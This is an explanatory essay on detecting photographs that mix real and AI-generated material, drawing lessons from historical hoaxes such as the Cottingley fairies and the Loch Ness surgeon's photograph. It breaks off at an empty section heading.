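# What past photographic hoaxes teach about detecting evidence that mixes real and AI-generated material

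## What is hybrid evidence, and why compare it with old photographic hoaxes?

Hybrid evidence combines real material, such as a photograph, a place or an object, with AI-generated material. The generated part can be very small. In January 2026, US federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer in Minnesota, over a protest that had disrupted a church service. Kristi Noem, the Homeland Security secretary, posted a photograph of the arrest in which Levy Armstrong looks composed. About half an hour later, according to The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026), the White House posted a version in which she is sobbing. The arrest and the agent beside her were real, but the tears were fake and made her look distraught instead of defiant.

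NOTUS, in *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist*, described the altered version as highly realistic, with no watermark or other sign of doctoring. The Intercept checked it with SynthID, Google's system for finding the hidden signal that its own AI tools put into pictures. The first test indicated that Google's tools had altered the photograph, but a later test labeled it authentic, and Google did not explain the discrepancy. Generative AI probably added the tears, but this is not proven. We know the photograph was altered because Noem's earlier copy exists and Levy Armstrong's husband filmed the arrest. Brook and Raza (2026) reported in *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images* that she never appears to cry in more than seven minutes of his video.

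Photographs that mix true and false elements are much older than AI. Nineteenth-century photographers often printed composite landscapes, combining the sky from one negative with the land from another (Habgood-Coote 2023, *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*). Most composites were meant to make a better-looking picture, but some were meant to deceive, and people eventually caught a good number of the deceivers. How they did so is the obvious place to start for detecting hybrid evidence.

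### Four ways to mix the real and the generated

The simplest kind of hybrid evidence is a real photograph with a generated part, which is what the White House picture appears to be. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) reviews cases from a rapid response group run by the human rights organisation WITNESS, which analyses suspected fakes for journalists and fact-checkers. It singles out "surgical inpainting", in which someone replaces only a small region of an image. Its examples include a picture of Nigerian officials at the Tokyo International Conference on African Development and one of Ukrainian children holding signs linked to the Azov military unit. The size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. *Seeing the Edit* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares removing a warning sign with swapping a dessert, and only the first matters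 if people believe the picture.

A faker can also pair a real object or place with generated pictures or papers, such as a genuine antique with an invented photograph of its former owner, or a real street with generated views of an explosion there. An expert who examines the antique will find nothing wrong with it, because it is genuine. Image generators can also depict one event from several angles, according to a Just Security article on human rights evidence, so one faker can supply images that seem to come from several independent witnesses. During the 2025 war between Israel and Iran, WITNESS's experts received a montage of four alleged security-camera clips of strikes on Iranian military sites. Although the war was real, the clips showed signs of generation or manipulation.

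Another kind of hybrid evidence is a photograph of a staged scene that someone then alters with AI. An ordinary staged photograph is an unaltered picture of a scene arranged to deceive, like the 1898 footage that passed off toy boats as naval battles of the Spanish-American War. Generative tools let a hoaxer stage most of a scene cheaply and fix the rest afterwards, for example by erasing a wire or giving an actor someone else's face.

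Finally, someone can print a generated picture, or show it on a screen, and photograph it. The new file is a camera original (the file or negative as the camera first recorded it) with genuine metadata about the time and the device, even though it is a photograph of a picture. Rephotographing also damages the evidence inside the image. WITNESS's experts once analysed a clip of an air strike on a Tehran street that had been recorded from a monitor playing security footage. Each copying step had stripped metadata and blurred the traces that detection software needs.

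### Altered, staged or miscaptioned

A viewer who asks whether such a picture is "real" is asking whether anyone altered the record, whether anyone staged the scene, and whether the caption is true. The answers are independent, and people make mistakes when they treat the three questions as one.

Eugène Appert's pictures of the Paris Commune are a good example. In 1871, after the French army had crushed the Commune, Appert set out to show the atrocities of its supporters. He photographed the real streets and actors in poses, replaced the actors' heads with those of actual Communards, stuck the pieces together and hid the joins with paint. He sold the results with dates and lists of names. In the 1930s, Habgood-Coote notes, a historian recognised that the events were staged but did not realise that the photographs were montages.

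The opposite error is to prove an alteration and conclude that the caption must be false. Investigators used a social media photograph of a Russian soldier, Stanislav Tarasov, to place him and his unit at Pavlovka, a site of artillery attacks on Ukraine in 2014. Two versions existed, one with a number on a tank in the background and one without. Russia argued before the European Court of Human Rights that the difference pointed to fabrication. Tarasov had in fact replaced his own profile picture with the numberless version, and the court found that Russia's hints of "potential" fakery fell well short of proof. The photograph still counted as evidence of where he had been, even though an altered copy existed. A clean record doesn't prove that a caption is true either. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* that a valid signed history of a file can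 show who handled it without showing that the event in it took place.

Even "altered" is hard to define, because a digital sensor usually measures one colour per pixel and software fills in the others. *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (Meding and Sorge, 2024) describes phones that go much further. Some Samsung models add lunar texture when they detect the moon, and Google's "Best Take" swaps faces in group photographs to give everyone open eyes. The European Union's AI Act exempts "standard editing" from one of its labelling duties without defining the term. Jia and colleagues offer a more workable test, which counts a picture as synthetic for a given question only if a generative step materially changed the thing the question is about. By that test, a Samsung moon photograph with added texture is still decent evidence that the moon was out, but it is useless as evidence about the craters.

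### How old hoaxes came to light

Photographic hoaxes have historically been exposed in three ways. One is confession. Two girls in Yorkshire took photographs of "fairies" that Arthur Conan Doyle published in 1920, and about sixty years later they admitted that the fairies were drawings on cardboard. A confession can reveal both that a picture was faked and how, but it requires a maker who is alive and willing to talk.

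Another is physical examination of the negative, the print, the object or the place. This depends on the deception having left a mark that an examiner could hope to find, such as Appert's pasted negatives and brushwork.

The remaining way to detect a fake is through another record that surfaces later and contradicts it. Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, recalls a 1926 photograph of Stalin with three comrades. Soviet retouchers removed the three in successive versions until Stalin stood alone, and anyone with the early print can see who is missing from the later ones. The Levy Armstrong picture was exposed the same way, but in a day or so instead of decades.

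### How an AI model edits a photograph

Generative AI changes physical examination most directly because of how the software makes an edit. When a user marks a region of a photograph and types "skis", the program first compresses the entire photograph into a much smaller grid of numbers, which keeps the content but loses some fine detail. It then fills the marked part of the grid with random noise and removes the noise in many small steps, guided by the typed word, until that part encodes skis. To preserve the rest, it resets the unmarked part at every step to the original photograph's values plus a matching amount of noise. *Order within Chaos* (2026) describes this procedure. Finally, the program decodes the whole grid back into pixels.

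In that last step, the decoder rebuilds every pixel, including those outside the marked region. *DiffusionPrint* (2026) builds its method around this fact. *TGIF2* (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect in a portrait to which a model has added skis. At normal size only the skis look new, but up close the teeth, sunglasses and beard have all changed slightly.

What an examiner can find depends on what the program does with the decoded picture. Some programs cut out the new region and paste it into the untouched original. This is a local edit in the full sense because the rest of the photograph stays unchanged. The version of Adobe Firefly that Mareen and colleagues tested worked this way, with a gradient to soften the border. The pasted patch has a different history from its surroundings, so software can look for a mismatch in noise or compression, much as an examiner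 might look for Appert's glue.

Other programs output the decoded picture as it is. This is whole-image regeneration: the model has redrawn every pixel, even where nothing seems to change, so no original part remains to distinguish from the new one. Mareen and colleagues found that regeneration destroys the traces that methods for localization (marking which part of a picture someone altered) normally use. Software that detects generated images may still flag the picture as a whole, but it cannot point to the skis. It can also flag a genuine photograph that somebody merely cleaned up with a generative tool.

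With the newest editors, such as Google's Nano-Banana, the user types a sentence instead of marking a region, and the model generates a new version of the whole photograph. Nguyen and colleagues found that the local traces of editing largely disappear in these pictures, leaving only the editor's faint pattern across the image, and a detector trained on one editor's pattern does badly on another's.

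These editors also change things that nobody mentioned. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026) shows the model Qwen-Image-Edit altering a fox and a woman's appearance in response to unrelated instructions. This matters in the Levy Armstrong case because the White House version, as Poynter (2026) reported, darkened her skin as well as adding tears. If an AI editor made that picture, someone may have asked for the darker skin, or the model may have produced it unprompted. It is impossible to tell which from the picture alone.

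### What the record of hoaxes leaves out

We know only about the hoaxes that somebody found out, so we can't calculate a detection method's recall, the share of all fakes that it catches. That is the number we would most like to have, but historians can count only the fakes that were caught, not the ones that were missed. If twenty hoaxers confessed, there could have been twenty in all, or two thousand, with the rest keeping quiet.

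The gap probably makes the old methods look more effective than they were. A hoax is more likely to be recorded if it was famous enough for people to keep asking about it, or clumsy enough to be caught. Appert's montages misled a professional historian some sixty years after he made them, and less notorious fakes have presumably deceived people more successfully. Rini raises the same worry about intelligence agencies, which may already have better forgery tools than the public has seen: "Would we know it if they already had?"

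In laboratory tests, researchers do know the total number of fakes, because they make the fakes themselves. Nguyen and colleagues, for instance, assembled 253,212 edited photographs. The weakness is that the edits came from automated instructions, so no one with a motive to deceive kept retrying each picture until it looked right.

### Whether the past is a guide at all

Two philosophers have given opposed accounts of what kept photographs honest, and the answer affects how much old cases can teach.

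Rini argues that people can rely on each other's word partly because liars and fools lose their reputations, and that audio and video recordings support this arrangement as an "epistemic backstop". Sometimes a recording corrects a lie outright, as Richard Nixon's own tape did in 1974. More often, people are careful about what they say of public events because somebody may have recorded those events. Deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings made with machine learning, threaten both functions. Rini mainly fears that people will stop trusting recordings in general, until a recording carries no more weight than its maker's word.

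She answers the objection that people have known about faked photographs for a century without disaster by giving four reasons why deepfakes differ. Moving recordings grip people more than stills do. Machine learning can produce enough fakes to swamp the genuine material. Video has supported trust in still photographs, but nothing similar would support trust in video if people stopped believing it. And liars who are asked for corroboration can now fabricate it. In 2016 Donald Trump's campaign denied that its manager had grabbed a reporter and said that no camera had caught it, but journalists then found two videos from different angles. Those videos were persuasive because nobody thought anyone could fake both overnight.

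Habgood-Coote thinks this gets the history wrong. He argues that photographs were never trustworthy simply because a machine made them. Viewers rely on a whole practice of taking, editing and publishing pictures, just as they rely on whoever calibrates a thermometer, and the practice works when its members punish cheats. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who sold portraits with "spirits" in them, the New York World asked who could trust a photograph again. In 1898 the editor of a photography magazine wrote that everybody "fakes". Newspaper pictures became more reliable because journalists, and then press photographers, built a professional identity around fact and turned "fake" into an insult. On this view, deepfakes make an imperfect practice somewhat worse, which is bad but not unprecedented.

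Part of his argument is out of date. In 2023 he could still argue that convincing deepfakes needed large sets of images, specialist knowledge and often a skilled impersonator, but tools that edit an image from a one-sentence instruction have removed most of those requirements. His remedy also assumes that the cheat belongs to a community able to punish him, yet when reporters asked about the Levy Armstrong picture, a White House spokesman replied, "The memes will continue."

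On the central point, though, the case favours him. The husband's video played the corrective role that Rini assigns to recordings. But AI can now produce video too, so anyone could have tried to dismiss it by exploiting the liar's dividend (the advantage a liar gains when genuine evidence can be dismissed as fake). The evidence was hard to dismiss because of who held it. A named man had filmed the scene in person, and the matching photograph came from Noem, who had no reason to help the woman in it.

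## Why did photographic experts pass the Cottingley fairies?

The altered picture of Levy Armstrong lasted about a day because other people held records that contradicted it, while the Cottingley fairies hoax lasted more than sixty years. From 1920, two men who wanted the fairies to be real controlled the negatives, chose most of the experts who saw them and decided which opinions to print. One expert endorsed the photographs without reservation, but Kodak declined to vouch for them and another firm called them a fake, so the usual account that children fooled the experts is only partly right.

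### A family joke

In 1917 Frances Griffiths, aged nine, was staying with her cousin Elsie Wright, aged sixteen, in Cottingley, a village near Bradford in Yorkshire. Google Arts & Culture's *The Cottingley Fairies*, based on a University of Leeds exhibition, traces the affair to Frances being told off for wet shoes and saying she went to the stream behind the house to see fairies. Elsie backed her up and offered to prove it if her father would lend them his camera.

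Arthur Wright loaded a single glass plate into his Midg, a simple box camera, and the girls were back within an hour. The plate showed Frances on a bank with small winged women dancing in front of her. According to the Museum of Hoaxes' *The Cottingley Fairies*, he asked his daughter Elsie why there were "bits of paper" in the photograph. In September the girls took another, of Elsie with a gnome, and he treated that as a joke too. Wright was the first adult to look at the pictures, and he correctly judged them fake without any test, probably because he knew that Elsie drew well.

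Around 1919 Elsie's mother showed the prints to the speaker at a lecture, and they reached Edward Gardner through him. Gardner was a leading member of the Theosophical Society, an occult movement, and he believed in nature spirits. He asked the family for the negatives. By the summer of 1920 Arthur Conan Doyle, who was preparing an article on fairies, had joined him.

### The examiners' questions and answers

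Most of the experts' answers survive in Doyle's *The Coming of the Fairies* (1922), which reprints his correspondence with Gardner. The record is unusually full, but two believers compiled it, and several of the opinions appear there only in summaries by Gardner or Doyle.

Gardner first showed the plates to Harold Snelling, a Harrow photographer with thirty years' experience, and asked what he thought without explaining what they were. Snelling said that they were single exposures, that the figures had moved, and that the fairy picture was a genuine photograph.

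In July 1920 Gardner went back to Snelling because an acquaintance of Doyle's had pointed out that the waterfall behind Frances was blurred, as if the exposure had lasted a second or more, yet the dancing fairies were sharp. Gardner later answered that the waterfall was twenty feet behind her and out of focus. He also pressed Snelling about paper and cardboard figures, painted backgrounds and other studio tricks. Snelling still maintained that the photographer had exposed each plate only once and that all the fairies had moved during the exposure. In a statement he let Doyle print, he called the pictures "entirely genuine, unfaked photographs of single exposure", with "no trace whatever of studio work involving card or paper models". He was wrong about the cardboard, even though Gardner had asked him about it directly.

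Doyle took the negatives to Kodak's London offices, where a Mr West and a colleague examined them and found no sign of superimposed images or any other trick. They added that Kodak could produce such pictures by natural means if it put all its knowledge and resources into the job, so they would not say that the photographs were supernatural. In substance, Kodak refused to certify the photographs. Gardner wrote that the company was "unwilling to testify", and later writers say that it refused a certificate of authenticity. Accounts of the reason differ. Elsewhere in his book, Doyle says that the experts feared "some possible trap", while Skeptoid, a sceptical podcast, says they considered it outside their scope whether the fairies were real or paper.

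Illingworth, a large photographic manufacturer that had once employed Snelling, also declined to testify. According to Gardner, the company said that clever studio painting and modelling could produce a similar negative. Snelling scoffed at this and said he would pick out such a negative without hesitation.

Another company judged the picture a worthless fake. Doyle, who said that "it would be cruel to name" the firm, reports that it took the background for theatrical props. Later accounts identify a dissenting firm as Ilford, the film manufacturer, which according to Skeptoid found some evidence of tampering. If this was the firm Doyle meant, the accounts disagree about its reasons. In any case, the reason Doyle reports was wrong. When Gardner travelled to Cottingley, he found the bank, the stream and the toadstools just as the photograph showed them, and he and Doyle used the mistake to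 discredit the firm's correct conclusion.

At the end of July, Gardner gave Doyle a fair private summary, writing that a studio could have produced the photograph but that the negatives held no positive evidence that one had. In print, Doyle went much further and claimed that he and Gardner had met every photographic objection.

### Why a clean plate proved nothing about fairies

The examiners were looking for the tricks that photographers of their day commonly used, such as double exposure. To put a ghost beside a sitter, a photographer could picture the ghost against a dark backdrop, which left most of the plate unexposed, and then expose the same plate to the sitter. Because the two images add together, the sitter's surroundings often show through the ghost. The trick was a popular amusement. *Power at play in paranormal history* (Ferguson, 2024) quotes a 1905 advertisement from Butcher's,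 which made the girls' Midg camera, for another camera with a patent "Duplicator" that let the buyer photograph a man pushing himself in a wheelbarrow. Snelling said that anyone with considerable experience could spot a double exposure at once. Retouching can also leave marks on a plate.

The girls did all their faking before the shutter opened. Elsie drew the fairies, cut them out and fixed them in place with hatpins. The camera then captured the paper, the leaves and Frances's face in a single exposure, which the girls said lasted one-fiftieth of a second, so the negative was an accurate record of paper fairies. Trinity College's *Fake News*, an online teaching project, notes that Gardner took the lack of retouching as proof and dismissed the possibility that an unretouched photograph could show a faked scene.

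A plate of real fairies would almost certainly have shown one exposure and no retouching, and so would a plate of paper ones. Because the result was equally likely either way, Snelling's examination should not have changed the odds between real fairies and paper ones. It could only make double exposure and retouching less likely. That would have impressed anyone who thought those were the only ways to fake the picture, as Doyle more or less did.

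The claims in Snelling's statement also varied widely in quality. "Single exposure" was a finding about the plate, and it was correct for the two 1917 pictures. "No trace" of card models was weaker evidence, because card in front of a lens leaves no particular mark on a negative. Its traces are in the scene, in flat figures, hard edges or a visible pin. Snelling's claim of movement was also doubtful. The novelist Maurice Hewlett looked at the published picture and was certain that the fairies were not moving. He thought they had the stock pose that illustrators give to dancers, which never looks like a snapshot of someone in motion. Even if Snelling did see blur, a breeze could have caused it.

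People who examined the scene in the photograph instead of the plate tended to do better. One of Doyle's correspondents, an artist, noticed the fairies' "artificial-looking flatness". Others objected to their fashionable Parisian hair, or asked why Frances was looking at the camera instead of the fairies. Doyle and Gardner answered most such objections by attributing a new property to fairies. When critics found the shadows wrong, they said that fairy bodies give off a faint light. Gardner told Hewlett that fairies would look more graceful than a running horse because they have no skeletons.

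Two arguments together finally convinced Doyle. The plate tests seemed to rule out any fake that a professional could not detect, and he thought two girls from a working family could not have produced a professional fake. These arguments left out a trick that needed skill at drawing but hardly any at photography. Doyle considered this possibility, but wrote that Elsie could only have done it with beautifully made cut-outs that she had kept secret from her parents, and "Surely this is a large order!"

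Gardner had tested Elsie's drawing and reported that her landscapes were clever but her fairies uninspired. It was a poor test, because Elsie was hiding the hoax and had every reason to draw the fairies badly. She had worked for a photographer, touching out blemishes, and had drawn designs for a jeweller. Three of her fairy watercolours are now in the National Science and Media Museum in Bradford. Ferguson sees real talent in them and doubts that Gardner ran the test in good faith.

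### The three later pictures

In the summer of 1920 Gardner gave the girls two better cameras, along with plates that Illingworth had secretly marked. The marks later showed only that the girls had used those plates. Frances recalled the gifts as an obligation, and her aunt kept asking for more photographs so that the men would get value for their money.

In August the girls produced three more photographs. One shows a fairy leaping near Frances's face, and another shows a fairy offering flowers to Elsie. In the third, several transparent figures sit in long grass around something like a cocoon, which Gardner said was a fairy "bower". Snelling told him that all three bore the same proofs of genuineness as the 1917 pictures and that the bower could not possibly have been faked. Gardner reported with some surprise that Illingworth now agreed.

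Ferguson says that the bower was the only one of the five pictures that involved a double exposure. Elsie said the same, although Frances always maintained that it showed real fairies. If Elsie was right, Snelling was most confident about the one photograph that used the trick he claimed any experienced man could see. That is worse for the examiners than the 1917 verdicts, because his method could not have detected paper fairies, but here it apparently missed what it was supposed to detect. Transparent figures are a classic sign of double exposure, but Gardner explained them by saying that this picture lacked the "denser human element".

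### Publication and the long doubt

Doyle's article appeared in the Christmas 1920 issue of the *Strand Magazine*, which sold out within days. He followed it with another in March 1921 and a book a year later. The press was divided. The *Westminster Gazette* sent a reporter to Yorkshire, who interviewed Elsie and each of her parents separately, found that their stories agreed, and admitted that he could neither prove nor disprove the claim.

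John Hall-Edwards, a doctor known for his work on radium, came very close to identifying the method. He proposed in the *Birmingham Weekly Post* that someone had stuck pictures of fairies on cardboard, cut them out and placed them near the sitter, or had pasted figures cut from a publication onto a finished photograph and rephotographed the result. The girls had used cardboard cutouts, and he was nearly right about the publication. But he showed only that the pictures "could have been" fakes, and Gardner replied by citing the clean negatives and the family's honesty. Hall-Edwards could point to no physical trace of fakery and no source for the figures, so the argument made no further progress for more than fifty years.

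The women's account shifted a little in that time. The Psi Encyclopedia's *Cottingley Fairies* reports that in 1966 Elsie told a journalist the fairies were "figments of my imagination" that she had somehow photographed. In 1972, Ferguson found, she tried to sell the true story through Sotheby's, which turned her down because it dealt only in very old documents. In public, both women kept denying that they had faked anything.

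### The picture in the gift book

In 1978 the magician and sceptic James Randi pointed out that the fairies closely resembled figures in *Princess Mary's Gift Book*, a children's book published in 1915, about two years before the first photograph. Elsie had copied the figures from an illustration of dancing fairies, changing little except to add wings.

People had already noticed that the fairies looked like storybook fairies, and Doyle had suggested that this might be because generations of people had seen and described real fairies correctly. That could explain a general resemblance, but real fairies would hardly strike the same poses as the dancers on one page of a recent children's book. The book's date also matters, because if it had come out in 1925, the artist could have copied the photograph.

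The match was direct evidence of what had stood in front of the camera, which no examination of the plate could provide. It didn't require the original negative or the girls' cooperation, and a reader with both the *Strand* and the gift book could have made it in 1920. As far as is known, nobody did, because printed pictures couldn't be searched by content and an investigator had to remember the right page.

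Randi's group also ran the photographs through computer enhancement and reported strings holding up the fairies. But Elsie used hatpins, and the Museum of Hoaxes notes that the tip of one is visible in the middle of the gnome. Doyle had taken this dot for a navel and argued that fairies give birth as humans do. If the hatpin account is complete, there were no strings, and Randi's group, like the firm that saw theatrical props, was right that the photographs were fake but wrong about the physical evidence. Examiners can easily make this mistake when they already know that a picture must be fake.

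### Crawley's study of cameras, negatives and prints

Geoffrey Crawley, who edited the *British Journal of Photography*, examined the case more patiently in a long series that began in 1982. The *Cottingley Fairies Collection*, an archive catalogue from Leeds University Library, credits him with revealing how the girls probably made the photographs. He worked out what the equipment could do in untrained hands. The Midg held a dozen plates and changed them automatically, and the 1920 cameras were among the simpler models then available. Doyle was well placed to know how easy such cameras were to use, because he had published thirteen articles on photography in the 1880s, in the journal that Crawley later edited.

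Crawley's most important finding, according to Ferguson, was that Snelling had considerably retouched the first fairy picture before the *Strand* published it. The evidence for this is strong. Gardner himself wrote in 1920 that Snelling had made new negatives from the originals and "intensified" them for printing, which sounds like a routine chemical treatment to strengthen a pale image. Privately, Gardner told Doyle that the Wrights had enclosed a note asking him to improve the negatives and touch them up. Crawley found this odd, since Gardner had presumably asked only to inspect them. Leeds University Library Galleries holds one of the new plates, catalogued as *Glass plate negative of Frances and the Fairies 'improved' at Gardner's request*.

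The *Strand* printed Snelling's assurance that the photographs were "straight untouched pictures" beside a picture he had altered. He may have been telling the truth about the 1917 plates, but readers never saw those. Snelling had helped make the photographs he authenticated, and when prints went on sale in January 1921, he received a third of the price of each half-plate print.

Snelling's improvements to the negatives may also have spoiled later tests. Doyle describes a lantern show in Wakefield where a sceptical operator projected the fairies at enormous size. The operator became a believer because the lines were fine and unbroken, and such an enlargement would have exposed any irregular scissor cut. Gardner's slides were made after Snelling prepared the new negatives, so the operator was probably judging Snelling's outlines.

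Nobody can now repeat the 1920 examinations. *On the trail of the Cottingley Fairies* (2024), a study of the negatives, describes mislabelled plates, intermediate copies that Gardner circulated, and 1917 originals that have gone missing. Doyle says he took "the negatives" to Kodak, and Gardner says other experts saw the originals, but given the state of the plates, it's hard to be sure that Mr West examined the ones exposed in the Midg camera.

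### The confessions

Elsie confessed to the journalist Joe Cooper, who had known both women for years, and he published the story in *The Unexplained* magazine in 1982. On 17 February 1983 she sent Crawley a nine-page letter calling the fairies her "jocular brain-child". That March, *The Times* published what seems to have been the first national report that the pictures were fake. Writers date the confession differently because some count from Cooper's interview, some from his article and some from the newspaper reports.

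The two women agreed that they had faked four of the photographs as girls, using figures that Elsie drew and they both cut out and pinned up. Each claimed to have taken the fifth, of a fairy bower, and Frances said until her death that she had seen real fairies at the stream. Elsie told Crawley that they had kept quiet out of pity for Doyle, who had lost a son and whom the newspapers were mocking. She said they had resolved to wait until both he and Gardner, who outlived him by decades, were dead.

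Randi had matched the fairies to the gift book before the confession, which came in a letter to Crawley prompted by his articles. The confession added the hatpins and the motive, but someone who had seen the gift book and read Crawley could have rejected the fairies without it.

### The same mistake with a detector

A test can only distinguish between explanations that would produce different results. Snelling's examination could at best show whether the picture was made with one exposure or two, but he reported it as if it showed whether the fairies were real or paper. Kodak's experts gave a much better answer. They said what they had looked for and that they had not found it, pointed out that a skilled faker could still have made the picture, and declined to conclude anything more.

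Relying on software that scores whether a picture is AI-generated can lead people to repeat Snelling's mistake. Suppose two teenagers today printed a fairy on card, pinned it to a bush and photographed it with a phone. A detector looks for traces that image generators leave in pixels, and the photograph would have none unless the phone's own processing added some. "Not generated" would be the correct result, but it wouldn't show whether the fairy was real. Even if a generator had drawn the fairy, printing and rephotographing it would probably destroy most of the traces. A detector can also mislead in the opposite direction by flagging a genuine photograph that someone has only sharpened with a generative tool, much as Snelling sharpened the negatives.

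Before testing a picture, an examiner needs to ask which kinds of fakery the test would miss. The plate tests of 1920 would have missed any prop that a child could place in front of a camera.

### Does finding the source still work?

Randi needed a good memory or good luck to find the gift book. A reverse image search automates much of that job. The user submits a picture, and the search engine converts it into numbers describing its shapes, colours and layout, then returns indexed pictures with similar numbers. A search for the dancing fairies could plausibly find the illustration today, though a drawing copied by hand and photographed outdoors is harder to match than a copied file.

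Searching for a source picture would be much less likely to work on an AI-generated fairy. An image generator learns from very large numbers of pictures and usually produces a new one that copies none of them closely, so there may be no original to compare it with. An exception is when a hoaxer supplies a reference picture, such as a portrait from which the model takes a face, because that portrait may be online.

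Searching for the real photograph underneath works better than searching for the source of the fake part. In the Levy Armstrong case, the tears had no source to find, but Noem's copy of the arrest picture was public, so anyone could compare it with the White House version. The same comparison works even after AI has regenerated the whole image, because a search by overall appearance relies on the people, poses and background, which usually stay where they were.

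A reverse image search can find the unaltered photograph only if the search engine has indexed it and the hoaxer kept enough of it to recognise. Most private pictures are not indexed, including unpublished photographs on the hoaxer's own phone. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a picture is genuine, just as Snelling's clean plate was weak evidence for fairies.

The investigator must also work out which version came first. Randi could rely on a printed book with a date and many surviving copies. Two online files are harder to put in order, because anyone can now use an AI editor to alter a genuine photograph and present the altered copy as the "original" that proves the genuine one false. Upload dates help if the platform recorded them, as does an archived copy held by someone with no stake in the dispute. Even when the order is clear, a difference between versions does not establish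 who made the change or why, as with the two versions of the Russian soldier's profile picture.

The Cottingley photographs would not meet these conditions. The girls took their own pictures of the stream and each other, so there was no earlier photograph to find. Only the fairies had a source that could be found, and an image generator would now supply them.

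## How much does a confession prove, and will hoaxers still confess?

Randi had already found the Cottingley fairies in a children's book before Elsie Wright confessed, so her confession wasn't strictly needed to prove the hoax. The most famous picture of the Loch Ness Monster is harder to judge, because no one has found a source for it or any of the equipment used to make it. The only detailed accounts of its making come from two stepbrothers, who spoke 41 and 57 years later and contradicted each other on several points. They were probably telling the truth in outline, though the reasons for thinking so aren't obvious.

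### A monster for the Daily Mail

In December 1933, after months of reported sightings, the *Daily Mail* hired Marmaduke Wetherell, an actor, film director and big-game hunter, to find the Loch Ness monster. According to PBS's *The Legend of Loch Ness*, he found fresh footprints within a few days and said they came from an animal twenty feet long. The Natural History Museum in London examined his plaster casts and announced in January that someone had made the prints with a stuffed hippopotamus foot, the base of an ashtray or umbrella stand. Wetherell may have been behind the hoax or been fooled by it. Shuker (2021), in *The Loch Ness Monster and the Surgeon's Photograph*, suspects him because Wetherell's family owned a hippo-foot ashtray.

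On 21 April 1934 the *Mail* published a photograph of a slender neck and small head rising from rippled water. Robert Kenneth Wilson, a London gynaecologist, said that he had taken it two days earlier while driving beside the loch, and that a chemist in Inverness had developed it. Two of his four exposures came out, and the second shows an object with a different outline. Wilson would not estimate the object's size (Hektoen International, 2022) and said only that he had photographed "an object moving in the waters of Loch Ness". His profession made the photograph more credible, since few people believed that a respected doctor would take part in a deception.

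### The admission of 1975

On 7 December 1975 The Sunday Telegraph (1975) ran a short diary item headed "Making of a monster", in which Marmaduke's son Ian, then 63, said that the picture was a fake. By his account, the *Mail* had seemed peeved when his father failed to find a monster, so his father decided to supply one. The two of them drove to Scotland with a friend called Chambers and a Leica camera. They had fitted a neck to a clockwork toy submarine that cost about half a crown. They picked an inlet where "tiny ripples would look like full waves" and the real scenery would appear in the background, and set the submarine to run just below the surface. Ian took about five pictures before a water bailiff turned up and Marmaduke sank the monster with his foot.

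A national newspaper had now printed a full confession, but Shuker found that no publication about the monster mentioned the column for almost two decades. Then a researcher, David Martin, came across the clipping and took it up with Alastair Boyd, a former art teacher who had spent years studying the loch. Ian had died in 1986, so they traced his stepbrother, Christian Spurling. Spurling told Martin in February 1991 that he had built the model, and in July 1992 he repeated the story to both men on tape. Deseret News reported his recollection that his stepfather had sent word asking, "Can you make me a monster?" Spurling died in November 1993, aged about ninety, and the story reached newspapers around the world the following March.

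Wilson's role became known only at this stage. According to Boyd and Martin, Marmaduke recruited Wilson through Chambers, a mutual friend, because nobody would have trusted a monster picture from Marmaduke after the hippo-foot episode. The stepbrothers' accounts differ in ways that affect how credible they are.

| | Ian Wetherell, 1975 | Christian Spurling, 1991–92 |
|---|---|---|
| Neck | Rubber tubing | Plastic wood, a mouldable filler |
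| Height | "Only a few inches" | About twelve inches |
| People he named | Himself, his father, Chambers | Himself, Ian, Marmaduke, Wilson |
| Who passed on the pictures | Chambers, as undeveloped film | Wilson |
| The grievance | The *Mail* was annoyed that Marmaduke found nothing | The *Mail* humiliated him over the footprints |

Shuker lists most of these discrepancies. The difference in the grievance matters as much. Marmaduke had announced to the whole country that he had found footprints, not that he had found nothing. His son left out this embarrassing part, and people who confess to one thing may still be protecting somebody over another.

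### Measuring the neck by its waves

In 1987, between the two confessions, the oceanographers Paul LeBlond and Michael Collins tried to work out the size of the object from the photograph. LeBlond had noted that the eye can't reliably judge the size of an unfamiliar thing on water unless something familiar is nearby (quoted in Center for Inquiry, 2003), so they used the waves for comparison.

A photograph shows proportions but not actual sizes. If the neck measures *a* on the print and a wave at about the same distance measures *b* from crest to crest, the real neck is *a*/*b* times as tall as the real wave is long. Wind raises longer waves when it blows harder or crosses more open water (a longer fetch). LeBlond and Collins estimated the wavelength from modern research on wind waves and weather information for the time, then multiplied it by *a*/*b* to get the neck's height.

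They got about 1.2 metres (four feet), with a range of 0.6 to 2.4 metres. Even the bottom of that range is twice the height Spurling gave, and Ian's "few inches" is further off. Shuker counts this against the confessions but adds that others have disputed the result. The palaeozoologist Darren Naish, who reviewed the famous monster pictures in Scientific American's *Photos of the Loch Ness Monster, revisited*, suspects that 1.2 metres is too high.

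The estimate of 1.2 metres for the neck is open to doubt because the weather information helps only if investigators know when and where the picture was taken, and Wilson was the source for both. If he was just the front man, the hoaxers could have staged the photograph weeks earlier, in a different wind. The fetch, which is the distance the wind has blown over water, matters even more. In a common approximation for waves that are still growing, wavelength rises with roughly the two-thirds power of the fetch, so a tenth of the fetch gives waves between four and five times shorter. If the estimate assumed open loch and the real scene was an inlet with a tenth of the fetch, the neck would shrink to about 26 centimetres, or ten inches, which is very close to Spurling's figure. This shows only how sensitive the method is, because nobody knows which inlet it was, and anyone can reach the right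 answer by choosing the fetch afterwards. But twelve years before LeBlond and Collins published, Ian had described picking an inlet where small waves would look like large ones.

Others also judged the object to be small, by different routes. The Museum of Hoaxes' *The Loch Ness Monster and the Surgeon's Photo* reports that in 1984 Steuart Campbell concluded it was two or three feet long at most and probably an otter or a bird. A contributor to Why Evolution Is True's *I can call monsters from the vasty deep…* (2015) had always felt that the ripples were the wrong scale, like the flames in a model city in an old monster film. Campbell was roughly right about the size but wrong about what the object was. Measurement could rule out a twenty-foot beast, but it could not distinguish a diving otter from a toy with a neck on it, because both are small.

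### What the uncropped print added

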